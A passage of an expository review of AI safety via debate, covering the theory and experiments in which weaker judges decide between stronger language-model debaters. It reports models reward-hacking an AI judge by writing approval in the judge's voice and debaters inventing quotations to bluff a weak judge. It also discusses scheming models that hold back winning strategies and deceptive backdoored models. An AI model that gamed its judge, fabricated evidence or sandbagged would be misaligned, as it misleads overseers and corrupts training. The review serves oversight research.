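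In the debate, both players saw the whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They announced their digits and then took turns revealing pixels, three each in the six-pixel game. The judge then chose between the two digits. The players could choose misleading pixels but couldn't change their values. Irving and colleagues also ran a harder version in which the liar didn't have to commit to a digit and won if the judge picked any wrong one.

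| Pixels revealed | Judge with random pixels, % | Debate, liar not committed, % | Debate, liar committed, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2 | 59.7 | 85.2 |
| 6 | 59.4 | 74.4 | 88.9 |

With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%, even though a liar picked half of the pixels. Part of that rise comes from the judge choosing between two digits instead of ten. But the liar got to try all nine wrong digits on every image, and Irving and colleagues counted the image as lost if any of them worked. In the uncommitted version, the judge chose among all ten digits, as it did with random pixels, and debate still added 15 points. The gap between the last two columns fits the reasoning about Hawaii, since a liar does much better if it can adapt its story as it goes.

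The test shows that an honest player can outplay a dishonest one when the evidence is real and the judge simply has not seen enough of it. It shows much less about the proposal as a whole. The players were untrained search programs that tried out 10,000 continuations per move on the judge itself. They did not use language, so neither could mislead the judge with a plausible explanation. The judge also lacked information rather than ability.

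The liar's wins were concentrated on certain digits. It was easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, probably because players could reveal only pixels that contained ink. An honest player could have refuted the 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have a stroke, but the rules didn't allow it. A small rule can therefore decide whether the honest player wins, which is one reason much of the later work redesigns the game.

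### A judge who believes the wrong side

Irving and colleagues list many ways the proposal could fail, and the first is that people may believe whatever they want to hear. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob may have no argument that changes the judge's mind. Psychologists call the tendency to judge an argument by its conclusion "belief bias". The theorem implies that some level of judging skill is enough, but nobody knows whether people reach it. They suggest having several judges vote, finding or training better judges, and learning which questions people can't judge so that those can be left out.

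A judge may also fail to understand the debate. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. One debater, Alice, says that the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8 on page 1729, and the two debaters narrow the dispute down to one inference. The judge might be able to check the logic of that inference without knowing what its terms mean. If Alice loses, she can't move on to another lemma, because she said this one contained the *first* mistake. Irving and colleagues expect readers to be uneasy about a judge who doesn't understand the terms, and ask whether a debater could slip in a step that only looks logical.

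The most alarming-sounding objection to debate is that it trains powerful systems to be convincing. "AI Safety via Debate" answers that the opponent protects the judge, and that making the debate less adversarial would remove this protection. If both debaters were rewarded for seeming honest, they could agree on the same lie. This answer is fair as long as the opponent can find the lie and the judge can follow the explanation.

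Researchers now test whether real judges are good enough mostly through experiments with language models. People still take part in some, such as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), whose title states its finding. In theoretical work, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, is studying the errors that judges make consistently. Irving started there as a research director in 2024 and left to found a nonprofit, as he explained in *Reflections on AISI*. UK AISI's alignment team, which works on making AI systems pursue what people intend, wants a version of debate that stops debaters from asking the judge certain questions. UK AISI says this would prevent the judge's errors even if nobody knew which questions caused them. Designing such a version is still an open problem.

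### A flaw that nobody can find

The second main objection came out of tests with human debaters. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) described how dishonest players had dodged questions and used ambiguous words, later claiming whichever meaning suited them. New rules could fix these problems. Under "cross-examination", for example, a debater can question a saved copy of its opponent that doesn't know how the debate continued, so a change of story shows up as a contradiction.

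They had no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is false and that there must be a mistake somewhere, but neither can find it. One of their illustrations uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to be a product of smaller numbers, although nobody has published the factors. If a number has factors, one of them must be no larger than its square root. In a slightly tightened version of the example, the dishonest debater picks a value X below the square root and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none between X and the square root, so the number is prime. One of the two claims must be false. To say which, the honest debater would have to know roughly where the factor is, and answering the same question for smaller and smaller ranges would reveal the factor itself.

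This is the prime-counting game with a Bob who can't count. He knows that Alice's total is wrong, but not which half to challenge.

The judge can't solve this by ruling that an argument stands until somebody finds its flaw, because then the obfuscated argument wins. The judge also can't accept "there must be a mistake in there somewhere" as a refutation, because a dishonest debater could say that about any long, correct argument. Barnes and Christiano thought the judge might see through the RSA case, since factoring is so obviously harder than the honest debater's proof. But they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying, and these looked much like honest ones. They concluded that debate could be trusted only where an argument is short enough to check, or robust enough that it would have to contain many mistakes to be wrong.

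Part of the difficulty is that experts often know things from experience that they can't break into steps a layperson could follow. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) similarly argues that an AI's advantage over people is likely to lie less in computing power than in facts it has learned about the world, and that the analogy with PSPACE leaves out those facts.

### Probabilities instead of objections

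The main answer so far is *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), which gives the debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks her answer into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, only gives each claim a probability and no longer has to find the false one. Alice must then pick a claim and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

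In the RSA case, Bob can assign a probability of about 50% to each of the two claims. Alice wants the judge to accept both, so she has to say which estimate is too low, but she doesn't know where the factor is either. If neither of them can find the mistake, Bob wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can do this, on average over many questions, without much more computation than Alice uses.

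Bob can also put low probabilities on the claims in a correct argument, so an honest Alice needs an argument that holds up under some doubt about each part. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this stability. If Alice has only fragile arguments for a true answer, the protocol rejects that answer, which makes debate less useful but doesn't let a false answer through. Their first definition of stability led to an error in the main theorem, and three of them found and fixed it.

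Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) illustrate stability with an example in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Alice claims that most of the 99 published papers on a question support her, which would convince the judge if it were true. If she says that 66 do and she is wrong about the majority, at least 17 of the 66 don't. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and has about a one-in-four chance of catching her, so repeating the debate a few times should be enough. If she says that 50 do, as few as one of them might not support her, and Bob's chance could drop to one in 50. Under the new rules, he can object that her argument is too sensitive, and she loses.

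Under this protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, not just on average, whatever the other debater does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it treats human judgement as a black box, asking it questions without assuming anything about how it works.

None of this had been tried when UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* agenda listed a trial of prover-estimator debate with human participants as an open task.

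### What debate would need

The aim today is narrower than in 2018. UK AISI mainly wants honest systems that it can trust with further safety research, and its researchers Buhl and colleagues wrote a safety case for that use. In 2025 they judged that the argument in their safety case "isn't that strong with current techniques", and UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* agenda describes every existing debate protocol as "insufficient in at least some way". According to UK AISI, debate would need the following to work.

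- **A protocol without obfuscated arguments.** Prover-estimator debate is the leading candidate, but it depends on stability, and nobody knows how many real research questions have stable arguments.
- **Good human input.** Random mistakes by judges should cancel out over the course of training. Consistent ones won't, because the debaters would learn to exploit them.
- **Exploration guarantees.** A model might deliberately avoid a winning strategy, such as a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about, so that training never reinforces it. UK AISI doesn't yet know how to rule this out. One idea is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's results hold up, it probably wasn't holding back.
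- **Continued training during use.** Even a well-trained model may behave differently on new kinds of work, so its answers would stay subject to debate and the developer would keep retraining it on the verdicts.
- **Low stakes.** Debate would at best keep the rate of wrong answers low, and a scheming model could choose where to make its few mistakes. It would therefore have to work where a few bad actions can't cause a disaster. UK AISI's example is a research agent in an offline data centre, which works for about 12 hours and hands over a paper. Developers use the paper only if it passes a series of debates, and they reset the data centre before the next job.

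The last two conditions fail for a system that could do great harm with a single action, and UK AISI has only early ideas for that case.

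## Experiments in which weaker judges decide between stronger debaters

The conditions on UK AISI's list go well beyond anything researchers have tested. Most experiments test only whether a weak judge picks the right answer more often after reading a debate between stronger debaters than without the debate. The result depends mostly on what makes the judge weak.

### Marking the judge

Experimenters score the judge's verdicts in oversight experiments, whereas in multi-agent debate they score the agents' answers. Scoring the debaters would be pointless in most oversight experiments, because the experimenter tells one debater to defend the right answer and the other a wrong one, regardless of what either model would have answered on its own.

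Experimenters compare the judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when it decides alone and under consultancy. If the judge isn't given a text, some also measure its accuracy when it can read the text, which gives a rough upper limit.

Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat. Suppose a judge believes a consultant with probability c when the consultant argues for the right answer and with probability w when it argues for the wrong one. Each case makes up half of the test, so the judge's accuracy is

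(c + 1 − w) / 2

With c = 0.9 and w = 0.7, the judge's accuracy in consultancy is 60%, not far above the 50% of a judge who always believes the consultant. In a debate, the judge can't believe both sides, so its accuracy is how often the right side wins. Kenton and colleagues accept that consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason. When the judge can see everything the debaters see, its accuracy when answering alone is a more demanding baseline.

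### Stories the judge hasn't read

The first results were discouraging. In Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues' *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), people who knew a long text wrote one argument for the right answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. Judges who hadn't read the full text then chose between the answers, and the arguments didn't help them. A debate normally includes replies, so the group added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). The judges again did about as well without the arguments as with them.

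In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) got a better result with human debaters hired from New York University's debate team. The judges, who couldn't see the text, were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. Human debaters argued better than AI ones, which raised the judges' accuracy in debates and lowered it in consultancies. Kenton and colleagues report that debate was no longer effective when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

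*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to show clear gains from AI debaters on this task. It used hard QuALITY questions about science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens, and offered the judge the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The debaters could read the story and had three rounds of up to 150 words each. A consultant got 300 words per round, so the judge read the same amount either way. A program marked every quotation as genuine or not.

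| Judge | Alone, % | Consultancy, % | Debate, % | Judge reads the story, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48 | 54 | 76 | 92.5 |
| Human | 60 | 78 | 88 | none |

The human judges' accuracy came close to the 89% that Pang and colleagues reported for people who could read the stories, although Khan and colleagues expect readers to score higher on the questions selected for their study. Letting human judges question the debaters between rounds did not change the judges' accuracy. When human judges were wrong, it was most often because the debater defending the right answer had chosen poor quotations, so better debaters might have raised the score further.

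Khan and colleagues also tested whether more persuasive debaters help or harm the judge. To make a debater more persuasive without training it, they sampled up to 16 versions of each argument and had another model, which hadn't seen the story either, pick the most convincing. They ranked the debaters by how often they won. More persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, because persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more than the side with the wrong one. More persuasive consultants led to less accurate verdicts. The debate result is some of the best evidence for Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least when the debate is about a story and the quotations are genuine.

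The quotations probably matter a great deal. Khan and colleagues point out that if there were no way to check the quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story and the judge couldn't find out. In that respect, the experiment resembles the 2018 game with handwritten digits, where the liar could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't change them.

### Nine tasks and four judges

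Kenton and colleagues tested whether these gains extend to judges weaker in ability. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and the consultant, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. The experiments used 128 questions from each of nine tasks and took about 5 million model calls.

Three of the tasks had an information gap, because only the debaters could read an article: QuALITY, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about short articles), and the version of GPQA with an expert's explanation. Five had nothing hidden: MMLU, GPQA, the program-code version of GSM8K, TruthfulQA (questions chosen to tempt models into false answers) and PrOntoQA (logic puzzles). The ninth, MMMU, had college-level questions with pictures that the judge could also see. Here is how each judge did after a debate compared with answering alone:

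| Judge | Hidden article | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | no better | worse |
| GPT-3.5 | better | better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | better | no clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | better | worse |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if debate had no effect, so p = 0.037 is only modest evidence when only one of four judges showed a gain. On MMMU, where only Gemini 1.5 Pro could act as judge, the difference was also not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

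Debate succeeded mostly because the debaters had information the judge lacked. Three of the four judges did better when the debaters had an article to quote from. Even then, every judge did best when it read the article itself, so debate is a poor substitute for showing the judge the evidence.

When the judge can see everything the debaters see, Kenton and colleagues think GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are the most informative judges, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro gained little or nothing from debate. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is partly because developers train and select models mainly for answering questions directly, so judging a debate is unfamiliar work that some extra training might improve.

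Debate beat consultancy on all types of task. But using three rounds instead of one, or picking the best of four arguments, did not significantly change the judge's accuracy. Kenton and colleagues call both results mildly negative for debate as a training method, since picking the best argument approximates training with less compute and more rounds are supposed to expose more errors. Stronger debaters led to more accurate verdicts, but the effect was smaller than Khan and colleagues found.

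In a more realistic variant, the consultant argues for whichever answer it picks as correct, as a deployed model would. Gemini 1.5 Pro picked the right answer on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, so a judge who always agreed with it would score 88%. On those questions, the judges were more accurate with this kind of consultant than with the matching kind of debate, in which one debater picks its answer and the other must oppose it. But they also tended to believe the consultant when it was wrong. After a debate, they caught many more of the first debater's wrong answers but also rejected some correct ones. A developer who uses the verdicts for training may prefer debate despite its lower accuracy, because a consultant rewarded for its mistakes will keep making them.

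### When the judge is a copy of the debaters

Gemini 1.5 Pro's result as a judge resembled an earlier one. Khan and colleagues had also run a limited set of debates on other question sets, in which one model played both debaters and the judge, and no information was hidden from the judge. According to Kenton and colleagues' summary, debate did no better than asking the model directly.

This oversight experiment is the closest to multi-agent debate. The participants are copies of one model with the same information, so any gain has to come from the arguments. Debate didn't improve the judge's answers, which suggests that one copy can't reliably recognize a sound argument written by another. This agrees with the finding that a debate among copies rarely beats a vote among them. If anything, the result is less favourable to debate than that finding, since the judge's single answer took far fewer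 model calls than the debate.

Unlike in multi-agent debate, one copy still decides for everyone, and the debaters still have to take opposite sides. Assigning sides removes useful information about how often the model gives each answer. If a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time, five independent agents will on average split four to one in favour of the right answer, and each agent can see that split when it reads the others' answers. In an assigned debate, the judge reads one case for each answer, however unlikely the model was to give the wrong one. This might be why Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse after a debate than alone, though nobody has tested that explanation.

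The result matters less for oversight, and Kenton and colleagues regard it as uninformative because nobody needs a debate to supervise a model that is no more capable than the judge.

### Predicting when a critic helps

Results are mixed when the debaters are more capable than the judge, so a developer can't be sure whether a debate will improve the judge's verdicts or just cost more. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for a way to tell in advance. They treated the judge's verdicts as reward labels, the marks of right or wrong used as rewards in training, but didn't train any model on them.

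In their version, the stronger model proposes a solution and argues for it. A second copy of that model, the critic, states whether it agrees, and a weaker model then marks the solution as right or wrong. Neither copy has to defend an answer it thinks is false. The baseline is the proposer arguing alone, which is fairer than a consultant that has to lie half the time. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one.

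Elasky and colleagues scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right solutions and recognizing wrong ones. If 70% of the solutions were right, a judge that approved all of them would be 70% accurate but have a macro-F1 of only 41%. The last column below gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge checked the solution itself, first with the proposer alone and then with a critic.

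| Debaters | Judge | Task | Solved alone (debater, judge), % | Gain from critic, points | Judge checked, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7, 65.2 | +14.0 | 99 → 98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5, 12.5 | +14.0 | 88 → 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5, 28.8 | +15.7 | 100 → 100 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7, 59.0 | +1.4 | 82 → 31 |
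| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2, 52.0 | −0.2 | 67 → 53 |

Debate helped in the first three pairings and made no detectable difference in the last two. The size of the capability gap doesn't explain the split. Qwen3.5-122B's solve rate was 8.5 points higher than its judge's and gpt-oss-120B's was 8.7 points higher than its judge's, but only Qwen3.5-122B's judge gained from the critic.

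Elasky and colleagues found two factors that did separate the pairings. In the first three, the critic on its own was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and in the last two it wasn't. The judges also treated the critic differently. Once a critic had spoken, the gpt-oss judge mostly stopped checking and instead summarized what the two sides had claimed. The two factors appeared together in every pairing, so the five pairings aren't enough to tell which matters more. The gain for Qwen3.5-122B also shrank to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt.

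When the critic helped, the main effect was that the judge approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Approving wrong solutions is the more harmful mistake in training, because it rewards the model for flawed work. The critic's opening statement provided nearly all of the benefit. Letting the two sides reply to each other changed 1% to 6% of the verdicts and left the judge's score about the same.

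In most of the experiments with language models, one good objection helped the judge as much as a longer exchange. This fits poorly with the theory, in which a weak judge depends on many rounds of narrowing the dispute, as in the prime-counting game.

Elasky and colleagues also describe an experiment by Engels and colleagues (2025) in which weaker models oversaw stronger ones in four games: debate, the party game Mafia, a game about backdoors in program code, and a wargame. Engels and colleagues measured the gap between the models on the Elo scale used in chess, on which a player rated 400 points lower wins about one game in eleven. For a given gap, the weaker model succeeded most often in debate, but in all four games its success rate fell as the stronger model improved.

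### Training debaters to win

The experiments above used prompting with existing models, but the 2018 proposal was to train models to debate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a model to defend whichever answer it was given to two-option QuALITY questions. On the questions they classed as hard, judges were right 65.7% of the time after a debate and 56.7% after an ordinary consultancy.

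They also ran a tougher comparison called double consultancy, in which the judge reads a separate case for each answer and the two consultants don't respond to each other. Judges scored 62.0% on the hard questions and 82.2% on the easy ones, where debate scored 82.5%. Most of the advantage over ordinary consultancy therefore came from hearing both sides. Judges were just as accurate after one turn of debate as after two.

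Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a much more capable model and measured both its accuracy and the judge's. RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI judge provides the rewards. Its usual problem is reward hacking, where the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better.

The model in training, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays two roles. As Alice it solves a competition-style maths problem, and as Bob it criticizes the solution. The judge, a smaller model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's answer is right. If six of the eight votes go to Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. The judge never changes during training. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

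Without Bob, Alice learned to hack the judge by writing remarks in its voice, as if it had already approved her solution. About 90% of her answers contained such remarks by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Alice's rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell.

With Bob in the game, Alice didn't develop these tricks, though she still took shortcuts. Her accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The two-point gain is small, but her accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

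The benefit depended on a rule that limited Bob to 150 words. In early trials without it, Bob wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, since the judge favoured length. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think that debate training will lead players to hack the judge unless the rules restrict them, and they admit that a short limit also prevents Bob from explaining subtle errors. They cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

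They also weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. Bob then began to bluff, sometimes inventing quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable and brought Alice's accuracy almost back to its level with the normal judge, where the reply had made no difference. So an extra round can help when the judge is weak enough, which is closer to what the theory predicts.

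### People and models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), tests people and language models as judges on the same material. The topics were ten scientific developments that laypeople might not know about, such as exascale computers. A typical question about supersonic aircraft was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only paid for some research and gave up. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements over three rounds. The judges chose a statement before the debate and again after it.

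Of the 92 people who judged a debate on their own, 38 (41.3%) were right beforehand and 53 (57.6%) afterwards (p = 0.028). Nineteen went from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong. In a separate group of 80 who questioned a consultant instead, 16 went from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong, so accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The consultancy group's average confidence nevertheless rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

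The comparison isn't decisive, because the group that read a debate started ten points lower, below the 50% expected from guessing, and so had more room to improve. The nine-point difference in final scores could also be due to chance with groups of this size. An accuracy of 57.6% is also too low for reliable supervision. Among the people who began with a false belief about the general topic, only 44% had the right answer after the debate, up from 20%.

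Here are some of the AI judges, which saw the same debates without any instruction about what to believe:

| Judge | Before debate, % | After debate, % |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma 3 4B are too large to be explained by chance, so the paper's title is a little strong. Because these models mostly knew the answers already, debate had little to correct. All but Gemma were more accurate after the debate than the people were. Carro and colleagues make a similar point. They also told the models to hold true or false beliefs about each topic, which lowered most models' accuracy to about 50%. Debate then raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 10, but did not improve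 Claude Sonnet 4's.

Carro and colleagues' results don't support their claim that debate also helps judges answer related questions. They showed human judges a debate on one question and then asked them another on the same topic. After the debate on supersonic flights over the United States, for instance, a judge might have to say whether a crash in 2000 involved a passenger flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second. The paper's introduction describes this as a benefit that transfers, but reports p = 1.0 in the same sentence.

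That p-value comes from comparing the 58.4% with guessing. Of 89 people, 52 were right, and guessing would produce a result at least that far from 50% about 14% of the time. Carro and colleagues ran many tests, so they adjusted the p-values upwards to avoid false alarms, which raised this one to the maximum of 1. Their interval for the true score runs from 49% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

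Their other argument is that people scored almost the same on the related question (58.4%) as on the debated one (57.6%). But the interval for that difference runs from about −15 to +13 points, so the data are also compatible with a large loss on the related question and leave open whether any correction transfers.

Carro and colleagues also tested juries. They regrouped people who had judged the same debate into threes and took a majority vote, and accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Letting people discuss their verdicts did not improve accuracy further. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on a verdict, a judge in the minority switched to the majority's verdict 54% of the time, and discussion lowered group accuracy from 49% to 44%. These judges were effectively holding a multi-agent debate about the verdict, and they conformed much as the agents in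 Wynn and colleagues' groups did. Discussion did help panels of seven that mixed different models with different assigned backgrounds.

### Debaters that lie on request

Together, the experiments support using debate to pass evidence to a judge who lacks it, and to check a model's work when the critic is better than the judge at spotting errors. They provide much less support for the purpose Irving and colleagues intended, supervising a system that might try to mislead its supervisors.

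In nearly all of these experiments, the dishonest debater lies because the experimenter assigned it the wrong answer. Developers have trained these models to be honest, and this affects how they debate. Carro and colleagues had to instruct their debaters to argue consistently, because the one defending the false statement might otherwise have drifted towards the truth. Khan and colleagues warn that debate may not suit deceptive models for this reason, and Kenton and colleagues note that honesty training may handicap the dishonest side. If so, the finding that truth has an advantage is partly due to the dishonest debaters being poor at lying.

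Training gives a debater an incentive to mislead the judge, since a false objection that wins earns the same reward as a true one. The invented quotations in the 2026 training experiment are the best example, though Bob's only aim was to win and his lies were crude.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues went further by telling Alice to give wrong answers and, in some runs, telling Bob to push the judge towards the wrong verdict. At first Alice obeyed, though she sometimes wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" in her solution. During training she began to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, because it was easier to win with correct answers, and her accuracy peaked at about the normal level. Bob kept inventing errors in front of the handicapped judge, and training didn't stop this.

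Kenton, Janzer and colleagues call this a relatively mild test. A model has no reason to protect an instruction in its prompt, so it abandons the instruction as soon as something else earns more reward. A model with its own goal could argue honestly while the stakes were low and lie only on questions where the judge was likely to believe it. Researchers can build rough versions of such a model. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to behave deceptively and found that the behaviour survived safety training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues leave to future work the kind of test that would put one of these models in a debate before a weaker judge.

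## Two designs that mix the methods

Some designs combine multi-agent debate with debate for oversight. Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, gave agents opposing roles to get more accurate answers. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, used collaboration for oversight, letting two strong models settle their differences before a weaker judge gives a verdict.

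### An agent told to disagree

Liang and colleagues wanted to fix a weakness of reflection. A model that is confident in a wrong answer tends to approve it again, a problem they named "Degeneration-of-Thought". To show this, they had models either reflect or debate for five rounds and marked by hand whether each reply disagreed with the previous one. Models that reflected rarely disagreed with themselves.

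Their solution is a second agent with instructions to disagree. Zhang and colleagues tested this method under the name Multi-Persona. It normally uses three copies of one model and works like this:

1. The affirmative agent answers the question.
2. The negative agent, whose prompt says that it disagrees with the affirmative side, gives its own reasons and answer.
3. A third copy, the moderator, reads both sides and decides whether the right answer has emerged. If so, the debate ends.
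4. If not, the agents go another round, up to a maximum of three. If the moderator is still undecided after that, it picks an answer from the transcript.

The two main tasks use questions whose obvious answer is wrong. One is to translate Chinese sentences into English when the literal translation makes no sense. For example, the Chinese phrase for destroying an enemy division literally means eating it up, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote "Eat up an enemy division." With the debate, GPT-3.5 wrote "Eliminate an enemy division."

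The other task is a set of 200 arithmetic puzzles. One asks for Alice's average speed when she walks up a hill at 1 metre per second and down at 3. If the hill is d metres long, her average speed is 2d / (d + d/3) = 1.5 metres per second. This is lower than the tempting answer of 2 because she spends three times as long going up. In the debate on this puzzle, the negative agent objected that the question gives no distance. The objection was mistaken, since the distance cancels out, but the agents then worked through the times and reached 1.5.

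Professional translators rated the translations from 1 to 5. The vote in the table is self-consistency, which works only for the puzzles.

| Method | Ambiguous words | Ambiguous grammar | Ambiguous grammar with context | Puzzles, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 3.14 | 3.43 | 3.57 | 26.0 |
| GPT-3.5, reflection | 3.43 | 3.46 | 3.63 | 27.5 |
| GPT-3.5, vote | none | none | none | 29.5 |
| GPT-3.5, debate | 3.78 | 3.67 | 3.67 | 37.0 |
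| GPT-4 | 3.41 | 3.63 | 3.65 | 51.0 |

Liang and colleagues emphasize that GPT-3.5 with debate translated better than GPT-4. Its lead is clear for ambiguous words, but only 0.04 and 0.02 points on the other two kinds of sentence. On the puzzles, debate got 15 more right than the vote. Each of those scores has a standard error of a little over three percentage points, so some of the lead could be luck. The vote may also have been a weak baseline, because the paper gives a temperature of 0 for its experiments and no separate setting for the vote. At that temperature, the samples would have been nearly identical.

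Agents told to agree on every point and agents told to dispute every point both did worse than agents with the standard prompt, which says that they need not fully agree because the aim is to find the correct answer. Liang and colleagues suspect that constant opposition turns the exchange into a contest. Most debates ended after one round, and the translations got worse when the program forced the agents to continue. Adding a third debater lowered the average rating from 3.69 to 3.58, and adding a fourth lowered it to 3.49.

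An agent that always objects is most useful when the first answer is usually wrong. GPT-3.5 solved about a quarter of the puzzles alone, so the negative agent's objections were justified about three times out of four. On ordinary benchmarks, most first answers are right, so the agent usually has to argue against a correct answer. That may be why the method never significantly beat chain of thought in Zhang and colleagues' 36 comparisons.

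### Why a moderator doesn't make it oversight

This method resembles debate for oversight in having two opposed speakers and a judge who picks between them. But the judge, called the moderator, is a copy of the debaters and has the same information, so it could answer the question as well as they could. The debaters get no reward for winning, and their prompt gives them a shared goal. The negative agent opposes whatever the affirmative agent says, so neither side is assigned the right answer. Liang and colleagues score the method on its output, which is a translation or a number for the user.

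One of the paper's side experiments comes close to oversight because it replaced the moderator with Vicuna-13B, a weaker open model, and kept GPT-3.5 as the debaters. The average rating of the translations fell from 3.69 to 3.47. By the paper's figures, GPT-3.5 averages about 3.42 when it translates the same sentences alone, and Vicuna-13B about 3.11.

At 3.47, the translations are almost no better than a user would get by asking GPT-3.5 once, but they are much better than a supervisor with only Vicuna's ability could have written. Even so, the experiment doesn't measure how often the weak moderator recognized the better translation, which is what matters for oversight.

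Liang and colleagues also report that the judge may favour answers from its own model. When GPT-4 moderated debates between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, it chose GPT-4's answer in 136 of 200 debates with GPT-4 on the negative side and 120 of 200 with GPT-4 on the affirmative side. But GPT-4 is also the better translator, and they didn't run the same debates with GPT-3.5 as moderator, so better answers could explain the preference just as well.

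### Agreement before a weaker judge

Jiang and colleagues start from the capability gap between judge and debaters, which may leave the judge unable to tell which of two sophisticated arguments is sound. Their alternative, disagreement resolution, borrows from mediation, where a third party helps two people reach agreement instead of ruling on who is right.

1. Two different strong models answer a question separately and give their reasons. The experiment continues only if they disagree.
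2. Each model reads the other's answer and reasoning, lists every point of conflict, and states which side has the better argument on each.
3. Each model keeps its answer or adopts the other's. It restates its reasoning in a few steps and rates its confidence as low, medium or high.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the models agree, up to five times.
5. A weaker judge reads the result. If the models agree, the judge can accept or overrule their answer. If they still disagree, it decides whose reasoning is better.

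Step 2 is supposed to find the "crux", meaning the premise, inference or smaller question that the disagreement depends on. If the models can't agree, the judge should at least have a narrower question to decide than the original one.

In one printed example, the models must make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each exactly once, and say which of five values appears as an intermediate result. The answer is 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o first answered 6, and Claude Sonnet 4 answered 3/7. Both models revise at the same time, so they swapped answers when each adopted the other's in the first turn. They swapped back in the second. In the third, GPT-4o moved to 3/7 again while Claude kept that answer, and the judge approved.

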